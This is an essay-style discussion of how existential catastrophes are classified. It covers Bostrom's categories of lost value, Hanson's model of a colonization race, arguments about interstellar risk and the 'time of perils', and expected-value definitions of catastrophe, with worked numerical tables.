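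Limiting only the value of good futures is the easiest way to keep the common-sense utopia from counting as a flawed realization, but it would also make extinction look safer than survival. Suppose that a common-sense utopia in one solar system is almost as good as things can get, while the badness of misery grows in proportion to the number of systems that contain it. A hell that filled all of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach would then be about 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a slightly higher than one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of such a hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

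## Value that is reached and then lost

A mature civilization may put its technology to excellent use for a while and then permanently lose what it has gained. Bostrom calls this ephemeral realization if the way humanity reached maturity made the loss inevitable, and subsequent ruination if later events caused it.

Ephemeral realization, which Bostrom describes as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness", and subsequent ruination can both be existential catastrophes even if the good period is very long by present standards. Ten billion people living excellent lives for 10,000 years would have 10<sup>14</sup> life-years, which is one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of Bostrom's lower bound on the life-years biological people could have in the accessible universe.

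### A civilization that breaks up after 10,000 years

Suppose a mature humanity flourishes for 10,000 years and then splits into hostile factions that ruin its future for good. Which kind of catastrophe this is depends on how likely the break was from the start. Here are three histories that fit the description:

- Humanity reaches maturity as several rival blocs. None can conquer or absorb the others, and each gains by cheating on the treaties between them. The peace lasts 10,000 years and then fails. This looks like ephemeral realization.
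- Humanity reaches maturity under a stable and popular world government. In the year 6,000 someone founds a religion that nobody could have foreseen, and its followers eventually tear the government apart. This looks like subsequent ruination.
- Humanity reaches maturity under a constitution that lapses unless people renew it every century, and each vote has a 1 percent chance of failing. The hundredth vote fails.

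The constitution is harder to classify. No particular vote was bound to fail, and the constitution could easily have lasted longer than it did. But it was almost certain to fail within 100,000 years, as a worldwide commitment to give up technology would be if it had the same risk of failure per century. Almost everything a mature civilization could achieve comes much later than that.

Any constant risk of destruction, however small, will end a civilization eventually, so if "bound to" only meant that the end would come at some point, nearly every ruined civilization would count as an ephemeral realization. A more useful test, which Bostrom recommends for judging maturity in general, is whether the conditions at the start gave a good prospect of realizing a large total amount of value. The century-by-century constitution fails this test, unless people could feasibly have amended it. A civilization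 with a one in a billion risk per century passes, because it has about a 95 percent chance of lasting 5 billion years. If it broke up after only 10,000 years, that would be very bad luck and would count as subsequent ruination.

Under this test, two civilizations could go through exactly the same events and belong in different classes. People living in the year 5,000 might be unable to tell which class their own civilization would fall into. Bostrom also doesn't say how to classify a civilization that began with even odds.

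### How a good start could decay

In Bostrom's example of a humanity that is bound to splinter into factions, the transition to maturity might have been the last and best chance to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. He doesn't explain why, but a singleton may be easier to form before maturity, when one group may have a large technological lead and everybody lives on or near one planet. Afterwards, all the factions may have nearly the best possible weapons and be light-years apart.

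Splintering does not destroy value by itself, but Bostrom lists three processes that could destroy it when nobody coordinates the whole: war, competition among machine minds, and a race to colonize space.

He thinks war is the least likely of these to go on forever, because a treaty or a conquest would probably end it. Rivalry without war could also be very wasteful, since rivals spend resources on arms and miss opportunities to work together. But if a future is dismal only when at least 90 percent is lost, factions that permanently spent half of everything on arms would not make it dismal. Rivalry without war would have to consume nearly everything to count as an existential catastrophe.

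Competition could do more damage because it can change what the competitors are like.

### The evolutionary argument

In the appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom outlined how a posthuman civilization might gradually evolve into one that contains almost nothing of value. He called such an outcome a "whimper". He offers the argument as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. In condensed form, it goes like this:

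1. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings, but this is weak evidence that evolution tends to produce valuable things. Only beings like us could have looked back and noticed the trend.
2. Human evolution is slow mainly because a human generation takes at least 15 years or so. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, and they could alter themselves in anticipation of competition.
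3. The activities that we value may not be the most productive ones. Agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" are at a disadvantage against agents who don't.
4. If everyone's property were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink. Without such security, they could lose everything and die out.
5. Society could prevent this by directing evolution, for example by taxing those without hobbies so that the hobbyists could compete.
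6. A society that does this will lose to one that spends nothing on hobbyists. Directed evolution therefore works only if no independent society can opt out, which may require a singleton.

People play, even though play seems unproductive, presumably because it was adaptive for their ancestors. Bostrom worries that nothing guarantees that valuable activities will also be adaptive in the future. The most competitive activities might not even involve consciousness. A civilization that began with flourishing people would then end up much like one in which unconscious machines replaced humanity at the outset.

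Bostrom says the singleton could be a democratic world government, or a friendly superintelligence under which a great variety of groups live as they please. It only has to be able to keep the competition under control.

Much of the argument depends on the step about property. Suppose that two groups each own half of a civilization's wealth. One group's wealth grows by 2 percent a year, and the other's by 1.8 percent because it spends part of its income on art. After 1,000 years the artists own only 12 percent of the total, but they are more than 50 million times richer than when they started. If their property is secure, it is hard to see this as a disaster for them. Bostrom says it would be a whimper only if the growing dominance of the others wasted enough of humanity's potential.

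The artists' share could not keep shrinking at that rate either. After 5,000 years they would own about one part in 18,000, but by then the whole economy would have grown by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>, far beyond anything the stars within reach could plausibly support. Growth would have to slow long before that. The dangerous period is therefore likely to be limited to the time when groups are still growing quickly and nobody has settled who owns what. The economist Robin Hanson (2008) similarly expects our descendants' behavior to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a "crucial era".

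There are other objections. Patience could make up for the competitive disadvantage of a taste for art, because a group that wants to live well for billions of years can put growth first and enjoy itself later. Some valuable activities, such as curiosity and cooperation, may also remain productive. And groups could be safe without a singleton if it is much easier to defend a star system than to attack one.

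These objections weaken the claim that only a singleton could prevent the decline. The cure also carries the risk of a permanent repressive regime.

### A race that burns the stars

The colonization race is a special case of the evolutionary argument, and Hanson (1998) models it mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In the model, space is mostly empty with occasional "oases", such as stars. A probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an oasis and builds a colony, which gathers resources and then launches more seeds. Oases belong to whoever reaches them first, because no one can enforce property rights against probes that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

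Hanson assumes that colonists vary enough in their values, and act independently enough, for selection to work on them. After a long time, the colonies at the frontier are those whose ancestors moved outward fastest. This happens even if nobody wants a race, because colonists who prefer to stay and enjoy the place they have settled fall behind.

Each generation at the frontier chooses how far its seeds fly and how long it waits before launching them. The frontier's average speed is *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance between one colony and the next and *T* is the time between generations. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, it has *N*/*A* surviving descendants. The fastest strategy that can last makes *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *N*/*A* at least 1.

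At the frontier, *N*/*A*, the number of surviving descendants per colony, must be exactly 1. If it were higher, some colonies could give up a little growth to travel faster and would pull ahead. So a frontier colony might turn its whole oasis into a thousand seeds, of which 999 perish on the way. The same pressure favors sturdier seeds. In Hanson's model, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far through the hazards of space are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

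Bostrom refers to Hanson's model when he warns that replicators might waste cosmic resources to beat the competition. But the model's predictions are less bleak than its title suggests. Hanson expects a long-colonized region to contain large quiet areas with vast unused resources, because the colonists take what supports fast growth and move on, and the few stragglers hurry to catch up. If a group that wanted to live well could settle those areas afterwards, the race might waste much less than Bostrom fears. Nobody in the model does this, because Hanson assumes that all colonists have the same preferences.

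The result also depends on many generations, because selection takes time. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops and so go through many generations. If probes instead fly directly from a few launch sites to distant galaxies, there are few generations and settlement uses a limited amount of resources. Competition might then favor different strategies.

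An agreement on who goes where would help even more. Suppose a group expands at 99 percent of the maximum speed because it uses some of its resources for good lives along the way. In a region reserved for it, the group would reach 97 percent of the volume that the fastest possible group would reach in the same time. If nobody enforced the reservation, a slightly faster rival would get to every new star first and leave the group nothing. Hanson says that his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones, and a civilization that settled property rights before launching anything would violate the most important of them.

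### Why Bostrom expects little subsequent ruination

Bostrom thinks subsequent ruination might be unlikely, perhaps extremely unlikely if humanity gets the setup right. He gives four reasons of unequal strength.

Once humanity has many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster confined to one planet can kill everyone, but one that spreads beyond a single planet still might.

A mature civilization also has fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, so the unpleasant surprises that Bostrom compares to black balls in an urn would mostly be in the past. But by the same definition, it can easily build every dangerous device that is feasible, so it still has to manage the risks from those devices after surviving their discovery.

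Such a civilization would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and plan for them. Bostrom admits that foresight doesn't help if nothing effective can be done, though he thinks mature technology would make action possible against a wide range of risks.

His remaining reason applies only if a mature civilization without a singleton is certain to degenerate. In that case, any civilization that has avoided flawed realization must have solved its coordination problems, which makes it better at preventing ruin. The argument is valid, but it counts badly coordinated civilizations as flawed realizations. This lowers the probability of subsequent ruination without making the future as a whole any safer.

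Bostrom's main exception is an encounter with intelligent adversaries from outside, such as extraterrestrials or simulators. In 2002 he imagined an intergalactic civilization that meets hostile aliens with significantly better technology and is slowly conquered. But if humanity is technologically mature, as he defined the term in 2013, it already has close to the best technology that is feasible, so nobody can have much better. The aliens would need some other advantage, such as a head start that gave them control of more galaxies.

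A civilization could also be lost if it is simulated and its simulators shut it down. Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the idea that advanced civilizations could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people like us. If they do, most minds like ours are simulated, and we may be too. Our simulators could then shut us down at any time, and no colony or weapon within the simulation would protect us. Simulating a mature civilization would presumably take far more computing power than simulating today's world, which might give them a reason to stop.

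A natural event could also cause ruination. If the vacuum of space is not in its most stable state, a transition to a more stable one could spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Bostrom notes that a transition triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment.

### Does spreading out make humanity safer?

Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney have argued that settling space raises existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian picture", in which settlements without a common ruler are in constant danger from one another, largely flawed. The paper accepts that strategic discussions of space should consider the risk of vast suffering, but warns that people may take the skeptics too seriously and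 delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), a forum essay by Jordan Stone, argues that spreading to other stars is dangerous even if settlements never fight, because some disasters could destroy a civilization of any size. Possible examples include vacuum decay, self-replicating machines that hunt down life throughout the galaxy, and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Having more settlements protects against a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, which threatens only one planet, but each new settlement is also another place where a disaster that spreads could start.

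Suppose there are 100 million settled star systems, and each has a one in a trillion chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys the galaxy's civilization. The total risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, which compounds to 63 percent over a million years and makes ruin practically certain over billions.

Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, quotes Toby Ord on the same effect. Ord says that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risks every century. Since settlement also protects against local disasters, security should first rise with the number of settlements and then fall. With some invented figures, let each settlement have a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself, independently of the others, and a one in a million chance of starting something that destroys them all:

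| Number of settlements | Chance per century of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

In this example, six settlements are safest, and a thousand are no safer than three. The actual values are unknown, and the best number of settlements would be far higher if spreading disasters were less likely or if settlements tended to fail together.

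The argument fails if no such disaster is physically possible. Stone gives a 50 percent probability that vacuum decay is possible and 20 percent that strange matter is, and says the probability that some galaxy-ending disaster is possible ranges "from 20% to 70% depending on the day". These are personal guesses, but even a 20 percent chance is hard to ignore for a civilization that might last billions of years.

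A commenter on the 2025 essay replies that probes racing apart at nearly the speed of light might get out of one another's reach, so that no disaster could ever catch all of them. This depends on the accelerating expansion of the universe, which will eventually cut off all contact between sufficiently distant regions. Without it, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually overtake anything slower. The commenter concedes that most of the value could still be lost, so this makes complete extinction less likely but does not rule out subsequent ruination.

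Stone considers a different objection one of the strongest. Independent civilizations may converge on the same moral views or all run on similar AI systems, and then none of them would want to do anything that endangers the rest. The objection applies better to deliberate destruction than to accidents.

If settlements don't converge, Stone sees three ways to reduce the danger:

- *Limit their power.* No civilization may own enough resources to start a galaxy-ending disaster, and an enforcer or the other civilizations see to it that none does. Stone worries that a galactic enforcer would conflict with free will.
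- *Limit how much they diverge.* Every new settlement follows the same plan and receives updates from a central authority, which makes the center a single point of failure.
- *Limit their number.* People harvest distant stars but don't live there, or they live in virtual worlds where nobody can affect the outside.

All of these require decisions before settlement begins, and most require something like a singleton. Stone's argument therefore undermines Bostrom's claim that many colonies bring safety but strengthens his case for coordination.

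### "We need not worry"

Bostrom writes that from a practical perspective "we need not worry about subsequent ruination", because we can't affect what happens after maturity except by making sure that humanity reaches it in a way that offers the best possible prospects.

The exception covers nearly everything that people today could do about the distant future. Suppose humanity can choose between two constitutions that both offer good prospects, but one carries a 10 percent chance of later ruin and the other a 1 percent chance. Neither is dismally flawed, so someone who worries only about the first three classes has no reason to prefer the safer one. Under maxipok, the safer one is better, because a ruined future is not an OK outcome. To choose well, people therefore have to worry about subsequent ruination.

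Bostrom's advice works better for dangers that nobody can affect yet. In 2002 he wrote that we can safely leave hostile aliens to future generations, while the risk of an evolutionary whimper should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. But present choices may matter even for the aliens. Stone suggests that if they exist, there may be a stronger case for expanding quickly, because a civilization that had waited would have fewer resources when it met them.

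Bostrom acknowledges that subsequent ruination is also worth thinking about because the gain from preventing extinction depends on the expected value of the future that follows, and therefore on the probability that humanity will later ruin it.

### The time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence in *High risk, low reward*. He thinks that high existential risk usually makes reducing it less valuable, which challenges the common view that the risk is high and reducing it is therefore astronomically important.

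His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 1 percent, it is worth about 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, and at 0.001 percent, about 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years.

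If we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks, we add *f* × *v* to the value of the future, whatever *r* is. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth half a century's value, and so is cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent. This is because survivors face the same risk in every later century, so if the risk is high, the future we save probably won't last.

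Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, they believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which its power has outgrown its wisdom, and that it will be fairly safe if it survives. Thorstad adds this to the model as a dangerous period of *N* centuries followed by a lower risk. In the table below, the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period, and we can cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. The last row applies his formula to a level of risk he doesn't list.

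| Risk per century afterwards | Expected length of the safe period | Worth of the cut if the danger lasts 2 centuries | Worth if it lasts 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 16 | 2.8 |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 160 | 27 |
| 0.001% | 10 million years | 1,600 | 270 |

In Bostrom's terms, the risk in the first column is largely the risk of subsequent ruination, provided that humanity has reached maturity by then. Each tenfold reduction in this risk makes preventing extinction today about ten times as valuable. The future Bostrom has in mind would require a much lower risk than any in the table. To have an even chance of lasting 5 billion years, humanity would need a risk of about 1 in 70 million per century.

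The stakes rise further if each century is worth more than the last. A civilization expanding in all directions at a fixed speed controls a volume that grows with the cube of time. If value grows in the same way and the risk per century stays constant, Thorstad finds that the same one-tenth cut is worth about 60 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and 75 billion times that value when it is 0.02 percent. He advises caution about this model because it assumes that aggressive expansion begins soon and continues for many centuries.

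Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a dramatic fall in risk and finds none of them convincing.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or how much it would help. If the world became politically united, for example, its government would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's. For a country with 5 percent of the world's population, he says, this would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important. That is far less than the argument needs. But this calculation leaves out Bostrom's reason for wanting a singleton, which is that it could end the rivalry that creates many of the dangers.

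In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should shift resources to safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that most of the feared risks come from technology, not consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one toward it. He also doubts that societies will spend as much on safety as the model's optimal policy requires.

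Humanity may settle space, which would protect people from natural disasters. But Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all causes. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He accepts that people spread over many star systems might be much safer, but thinks this is many millennia away. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that without a game-changer "in the long run we're stuffed", but argues that Thorstad is too quick to dismiss settlement, since a widely distributed species seems more likely to survive.

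Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the danger by putting civilization under one agency that can manage existential risks. Bostrom expects little ruination after maturity for a similar reason, so the two disagree less directly than it seems. Thorstad shows that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if later risk becomes extremely low. Bostrom gives reasons why risk might fall that far, but most of them assume that humanity has already reached maturity safely.

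Someone who is unsure whether the risk will fall can still reject Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 1 in 100 million per century. On Thorstad's formula, that possibility alone makes the one-tenth cut worth about 16,000 centuries. One percent may be too high, since few quantities rise quickly, fall almost to zero and stay there for billions of years. But even at 1 in 100,000, the cut would be worth 16 centuries.

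### Could choices made now last that long?

The risk will stay that low for billions of years only if something keeps it there. The most discussed mechanism is lock-in, in which some feature of a society becomes so stable that it will very probably last for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could make this technically possible. In the simplest case, a singleton with unchanging values locks them in for everyone it governs.

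The evidence for lock-in is thin, since no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years. Holden Karnofsky's view that this may be the most important century in history relies on lock-in, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his main treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report backs it.

Starting an uncontrolled process might bind humanity as firmly as a permanent government would. Bostrom warned in 2002 that a colonization race or the wrong kind of evolutionary process could be difficult or impossible to halt once begun, and that the only feasible remedy may be to prevent it from starting. Stone worries that a single interstellar mission could begin an expansion that nobody controls. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for such a mission.

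The first launch may not be the point of no return, however. Later ships could overtake the slow early ones and offer the settlers a place in a common system of government. The settlers might refuse, and might be able to defend themselves for a time. Stone therefore wants a period of long reflection before expansion. On Bostrom's figures, even a million years of reflection would sacrifice little, though someone would have to stop everyone else from leaving in the meantime.

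Lock-in also makes it harder to correct mistakes. A permanent world government could prevent splintering, wasteful races and most kinds of later ruin, but if its founders chose badly, it would turn a temporary error into a flawed realization. Locking in only a few rules, such as a division of the galaxies and a ban on attacking neighbors, would leave people free to change their minds about everything else. But these rules would need an enforcer strong enough to uphold them for billions of years that never used its strength for anything else.

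## Sorting a case when values and outcomes are uncertain

Anyone setting rules for the next billion years has to choose them long before their effects appear, and people may disagree about which effects would be good. Uncertainty about outcomes and values makes the four classes harder to apply, because we need to know how a history ends and, in some cases, how valuable it was before we can place it in one of them.

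### Where the value judgments come in

Bostrom's criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive, but his criteria for flawed realization and subsequent ruination also require a judgment about how good the future is.

Greaves points out that people with different values will disagree under either kind of definition. Under a descriptive definition, they can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad such catastrophes are. Under an evaluative definition, they can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She finds neither kind clearly better for discussion.

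Only some disagreements about values affect how a case is classified under the four-class scheme. Two people who disagree about whether a peaceful, childless end of humanity would be bad can still agree that it is extinction. But if they disagree about whether blissful machines without any freedom have good lives, they can't agree that a future full of such machines is a flawed realization.

### Acting without knowing what is good

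Bostrom treats uncertainty about values much as he treats uncertainty about facts. An outcome can be a risk for people who can't tell whether it would be bad, just as a cave is unsafe for people who can't tell whether it contains a lion.

In Bostrom's example, an event would reduce biodiversity but have no other significant effect and harm no being that matters morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but if we are sure that the event would not be good, we have a reason to prefer that it not happen. He therefore counts a situation as an existential risk when we know exactly what will happen and reasonably judge that the outcome might be existentially bad, even if nothing about it is in fact bad.

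The example is easy because no moral theory in it favors the event. The blissful machines are a harder case because, if only the quality of experience matters, that future may be close to the best possible, and preventing it would be an enormous loss. We therefore can't decide whether to allow or prevent it just by being cautious. Bostrom says we should clearly take moral uncertainty into account, but that exactly how to do so is an open question.

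He also describes a case in which the facts are certain. A fully reliable genie offers to grant humanity any wish for its future, and everyone agrees on the same wish. Bostrom thinks humanity would still face a serious existential risk, because the future that seemed most desirable when people chose it could be dismally flawed. A society that took slavery for granted, for example, could have wished for a rich and peaceful version of itself.

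Agreement does not protect against this, because everyone can make the same mistake. Cremer and Kemp (2022), in *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*, list accommodating value pluralism among the field's general challenges. The genie case gives another reason to want some pluralism, since a flaw is more likely to be noticed if somebody objects to the wish.

A careful wish would leave people able to change their minds. This fits Bostrom's advice to keep options open, including by preserving humanity's ability to recognize value. He adds in a note that humanity should keep deliberating about the central moral questions and avoid irrevocable mistakes in the meantime.

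His condition that humanity's values stay uncorrupted is hard to check. People whose values had become corrupted would probably believe their values had improved. One can ask whether the change came from arguments and experience or from manipulation, but that test would not catch an honest mistake.

### A regime that might fall

Even people who agree about values have to judge events before they know the results. For example, they have to decide whether a totalitarian takeover is an existential catastrophe when there is a slight chance of escape, as in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case.

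If we don't count an event that humanity might later escape as an existential catastrophe, we leave out something we want to avoid for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. If we do count it, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute this problem to the fact that "potential isn't binary", so they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

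Greaves defines an existential catastrophe more exactly, as an event that lowers the expected value of the future by more than some large fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would lower it. This comparison leaves out value unrelated to humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

Her version of the regime, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. Suppose that the future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, that escape would restore the full 100, that permanent dictatorship is worth 5, and that extinction is worth 0. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The takeover has therefore destroyed about 94 percent as much expected value as extinction would have.

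Other chances of escape give these results:

| Chance of escape | Expected value under the regime | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95% |
| 1% | 5.95 | 94% |
| 5% | 9.75 | 90% |
| 20% | 24 | 76% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5% |

With a 90 percent threshold, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if the chance of escape is at most about 5 percent. With a 50 percent threshold, that limit rises to about 47 percent.

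If humanity escapes, the takeover was still a catastrophe, and the escape is an existential eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape disappears instead, that may be a second existential catastrophe, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord say, but it depends on how bad the regime is. In the worked example, expected value would fall from 5.95 to 5, a further loss of only 16 percent. If life under the regime were worth 0.05 instead of 5, nearly all the remaining value would come from the chance of escape, and losing that chance would reduce expected value by another 95 percent.

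Greaves's condition gives the wrong result if the future is likely to be worse than extinction. Suppose the expected value of the future is −10 and the value of extinction is 0. Extinction would then cause a loss of −10 (a gain of 10), and 90 percent of that loss is −9. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is more than −9, so it would meet the condition for an existential catastrophe.

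### Could "potential" do the same work?

Bostrom's definition refers to potential instead of expected value. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out some ways to define potential precisely. It could be the value of the best future still open to us, or the value we could expect if we followed the best possible policy.

Greaves rejects both readings. On the first, the takeover destroys no potential, because the best future remains open under the dictatorship with the escape hatch. Perhaps no event ever destroys potential on this reading, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. The second reading is also too optimistic, because it assumes that people will follow the best policy. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because we don't expect them to.

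She concludes that, on the most plausible account, potential is equivalent to expected value. Toby Ord's definition, which Convergence Analysis quotes, also refers to potential, but he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery" and leaves the threshold vague. In practice, he would reach the same verdict on the regime.

### Bad news and real losses

Expected value depends on probabilities, which change when people learn something. If astronomers discovered a comet on course to kill everyone, people's estimate of the future's expected value would collapse that day. If the definition uses these estimates, the discovery is the catastrophe, even though the comet was already coming. In a forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, one commenter drew the absurd conclusion that we should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an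 Existential Risk?* gives a related example, in which we learn that the universe is much smaller than we thought.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective probabilities to avoid this. When asked what these are, one of them suggested imagining an external observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. The observer's information must be imperfect because, if the laws of physics are deterministic, a perfectly informed observer would always give the actual future a probability of 1, and no event could ever change the expected value.

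Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning those that a person's evidence supports, so she needs another way to keep bad news from counting as a catastrophe. In her test case, "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and makes most people's lives grim. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this until everyone finds out later.

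Suppose the resistance had a 60 percent chance of success, based on the evidence. With the same values as before, expected value under the regime was 5 + 0.6 × 95 = 62. After the discovery, it fell to 5, a drop of 92 percent, even though the takeover had already done the damage to the future.

There are two ways to work out what difference the discovery makes:

- *Conditioning* asks what we should believe once we learn that the event has happened. Learning that people have found proof of a permanent dictatorship makes it nearly certain that the dictatorship is permanent, so expected value falls to 5 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.
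- *Counterfactual imaging* asks what the event would bring about. Finding proof doesn't make a regime any stronger. We therefore keep the 60 percent chance that the regime is weak and imagine the discovery happening in either case. If the regime is weak, the proof is misleading. Expected value stays at 62, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

Greaves chooses imaging, although she thinks the choice matters little in practice. Nobody could make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

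Imaging doesn't settle whether the takeover itself is an existential catastrophe, because that depends on how we describe the event. Suppose that before it happened, the evidence also gave any such regime a 60 percent chance of falling. Then the event "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value from 100 to 62, which is not an existential catastrophe on either threshold. The event "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 5, which is an existential catastrophe on both. To get the verdict Greaves wants, we have to include the permanence in the description, though nobody outside the inner circle could have described the takeover that way.

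Objective chances avoid this, because the chance of escape fell to almost nothing at the takeover. But Greaves finds it hard to say which chances count. The chances given by fundamental physics don't work, for the reason given above. Chances at the level of politics or psychology might, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. But there are many such levels of description, and the answer might vary between them.

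Her own choice has another odd result. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Supposing that it happened then changes nothing, so it doesn't count as a catastrophe. She suggests saying that it *was* a catastrophe relative to the evidence available beforehand.

We could leave probabilities out of the definition and count only what an event actually leads to. Then people living under the dictatorship with the escape hatch could say only that the takeover was 99 percent likely to have been an existential catastrophe. Seemingly harmless acts could also qualify. Helping someone across the road slightly changes the timing of later events, which affects which children people conceive, and one of those children might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it strange to call the help a catastrophe,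 but she doubts that the label would do any harm, since not helping could just as easily have had the same result.

### What becomes of the four classes

The classes also depend on how things actually turn out, so on an expected-value definition they can no longer be the test for whether an event is a catastrophe. They describe the ways in which value is lost. Here is an invented example, in which a nuclear war changes the chances of five outcomes:

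| Outcome | Value | Chance before the war | Chance after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good mature future | 100 | 80% | 5% |
| Human extinction | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Permanent stagnation | 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Flawed realization | 5 | 4% | 4% |
| Subsequent ruination | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The war cuts expected value from 80.35 to 5.9, a loss of 93 percent. The survivors can call it an existential catastrophe at once, without knowing which class their history will belong to. The classes are still useful for setting priorities. The probability of a good future has fallen by 75 percentage points, while the probability of stagnation has risen by 55 and that of extinction by 20, so helping people rebuild is probably more urgent than anything else.

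This approach can also handle smaller losses. Arepo argues that there is little reason to sharply distinguish recoverable from unrecoverable states, since all of them only change the probability of eventual success. In his model, even a setback as minor as the 2008 financial crisis carries some long-term risk. He also warns that, on some pessimistic assumptions, humanity's chances of success are already so low that a probabilistic definition of "unrecoverable" would include our present state.

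Judging events one at a time can miss a large combined loss. Suppose that five events in a row each destroy 40 percent of the remaining expected value. None of them is an existential catastrophe, even on the 50 percent threshold, but together they destroy 92 percent. If the future then turns out as badly as expected, it may well be a stagnation or a flawed realization, and nobody could identify a single event that caused it.

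Expected value can also depend almost entirely on a very unlikely outcome. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, one commenter doubted that losing a small chance of an enormous gain should count as a catastrophe. Another replied that Bostrom has this situation in mind, since a small chance of settling the galaxy accounts for much of the expected value. In the earlier gamble against the comfortable plateau, a one in a million chance of settling the accessible universe outweighed a billion good years on Earth. Losing only that chance would be an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, even though it would make no difference to anyone in 999,999 cases out of a million.

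People's values are harder to see in a single number than in a list of outcomes. Cremer and Kemp describe the expected-value definitions as "more abstract, but very similar" versions of Bostrom's, and they are right that the change doesn't make the concept neutral. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world, so the definition is only as uncontroversial as the values someone puts into it.

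If people are unsure about values, they have to average over moral theories as well as outcomes. Suppose a future of blissful machines is worth 100 on one theory and 2 on another, and we find the theories equally plausible, so its expected value is 51. If the alternative is worth 60 on both theories, choosing the machines lowers expected value by 15 percent, which is not an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's terms, though, that choice carries a 50 percent risk of flawed realization. The average doesn't show this risk, but it includes the possible gain, which the class label leaves out.

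The average also assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several ways to construct such a scale and finds no consensus on which is right, or on whether value can be meaningfully compared across theories at all. Some of these scales give enormous weight to theories on which the best futures are extremely good. If each more extreme theory raises the stakes a hundredfold and is only a tenth as plausible, it adds ten times as much to the average as the one before. The sum then grows without limit, so "a large fraction" of it is undefined.

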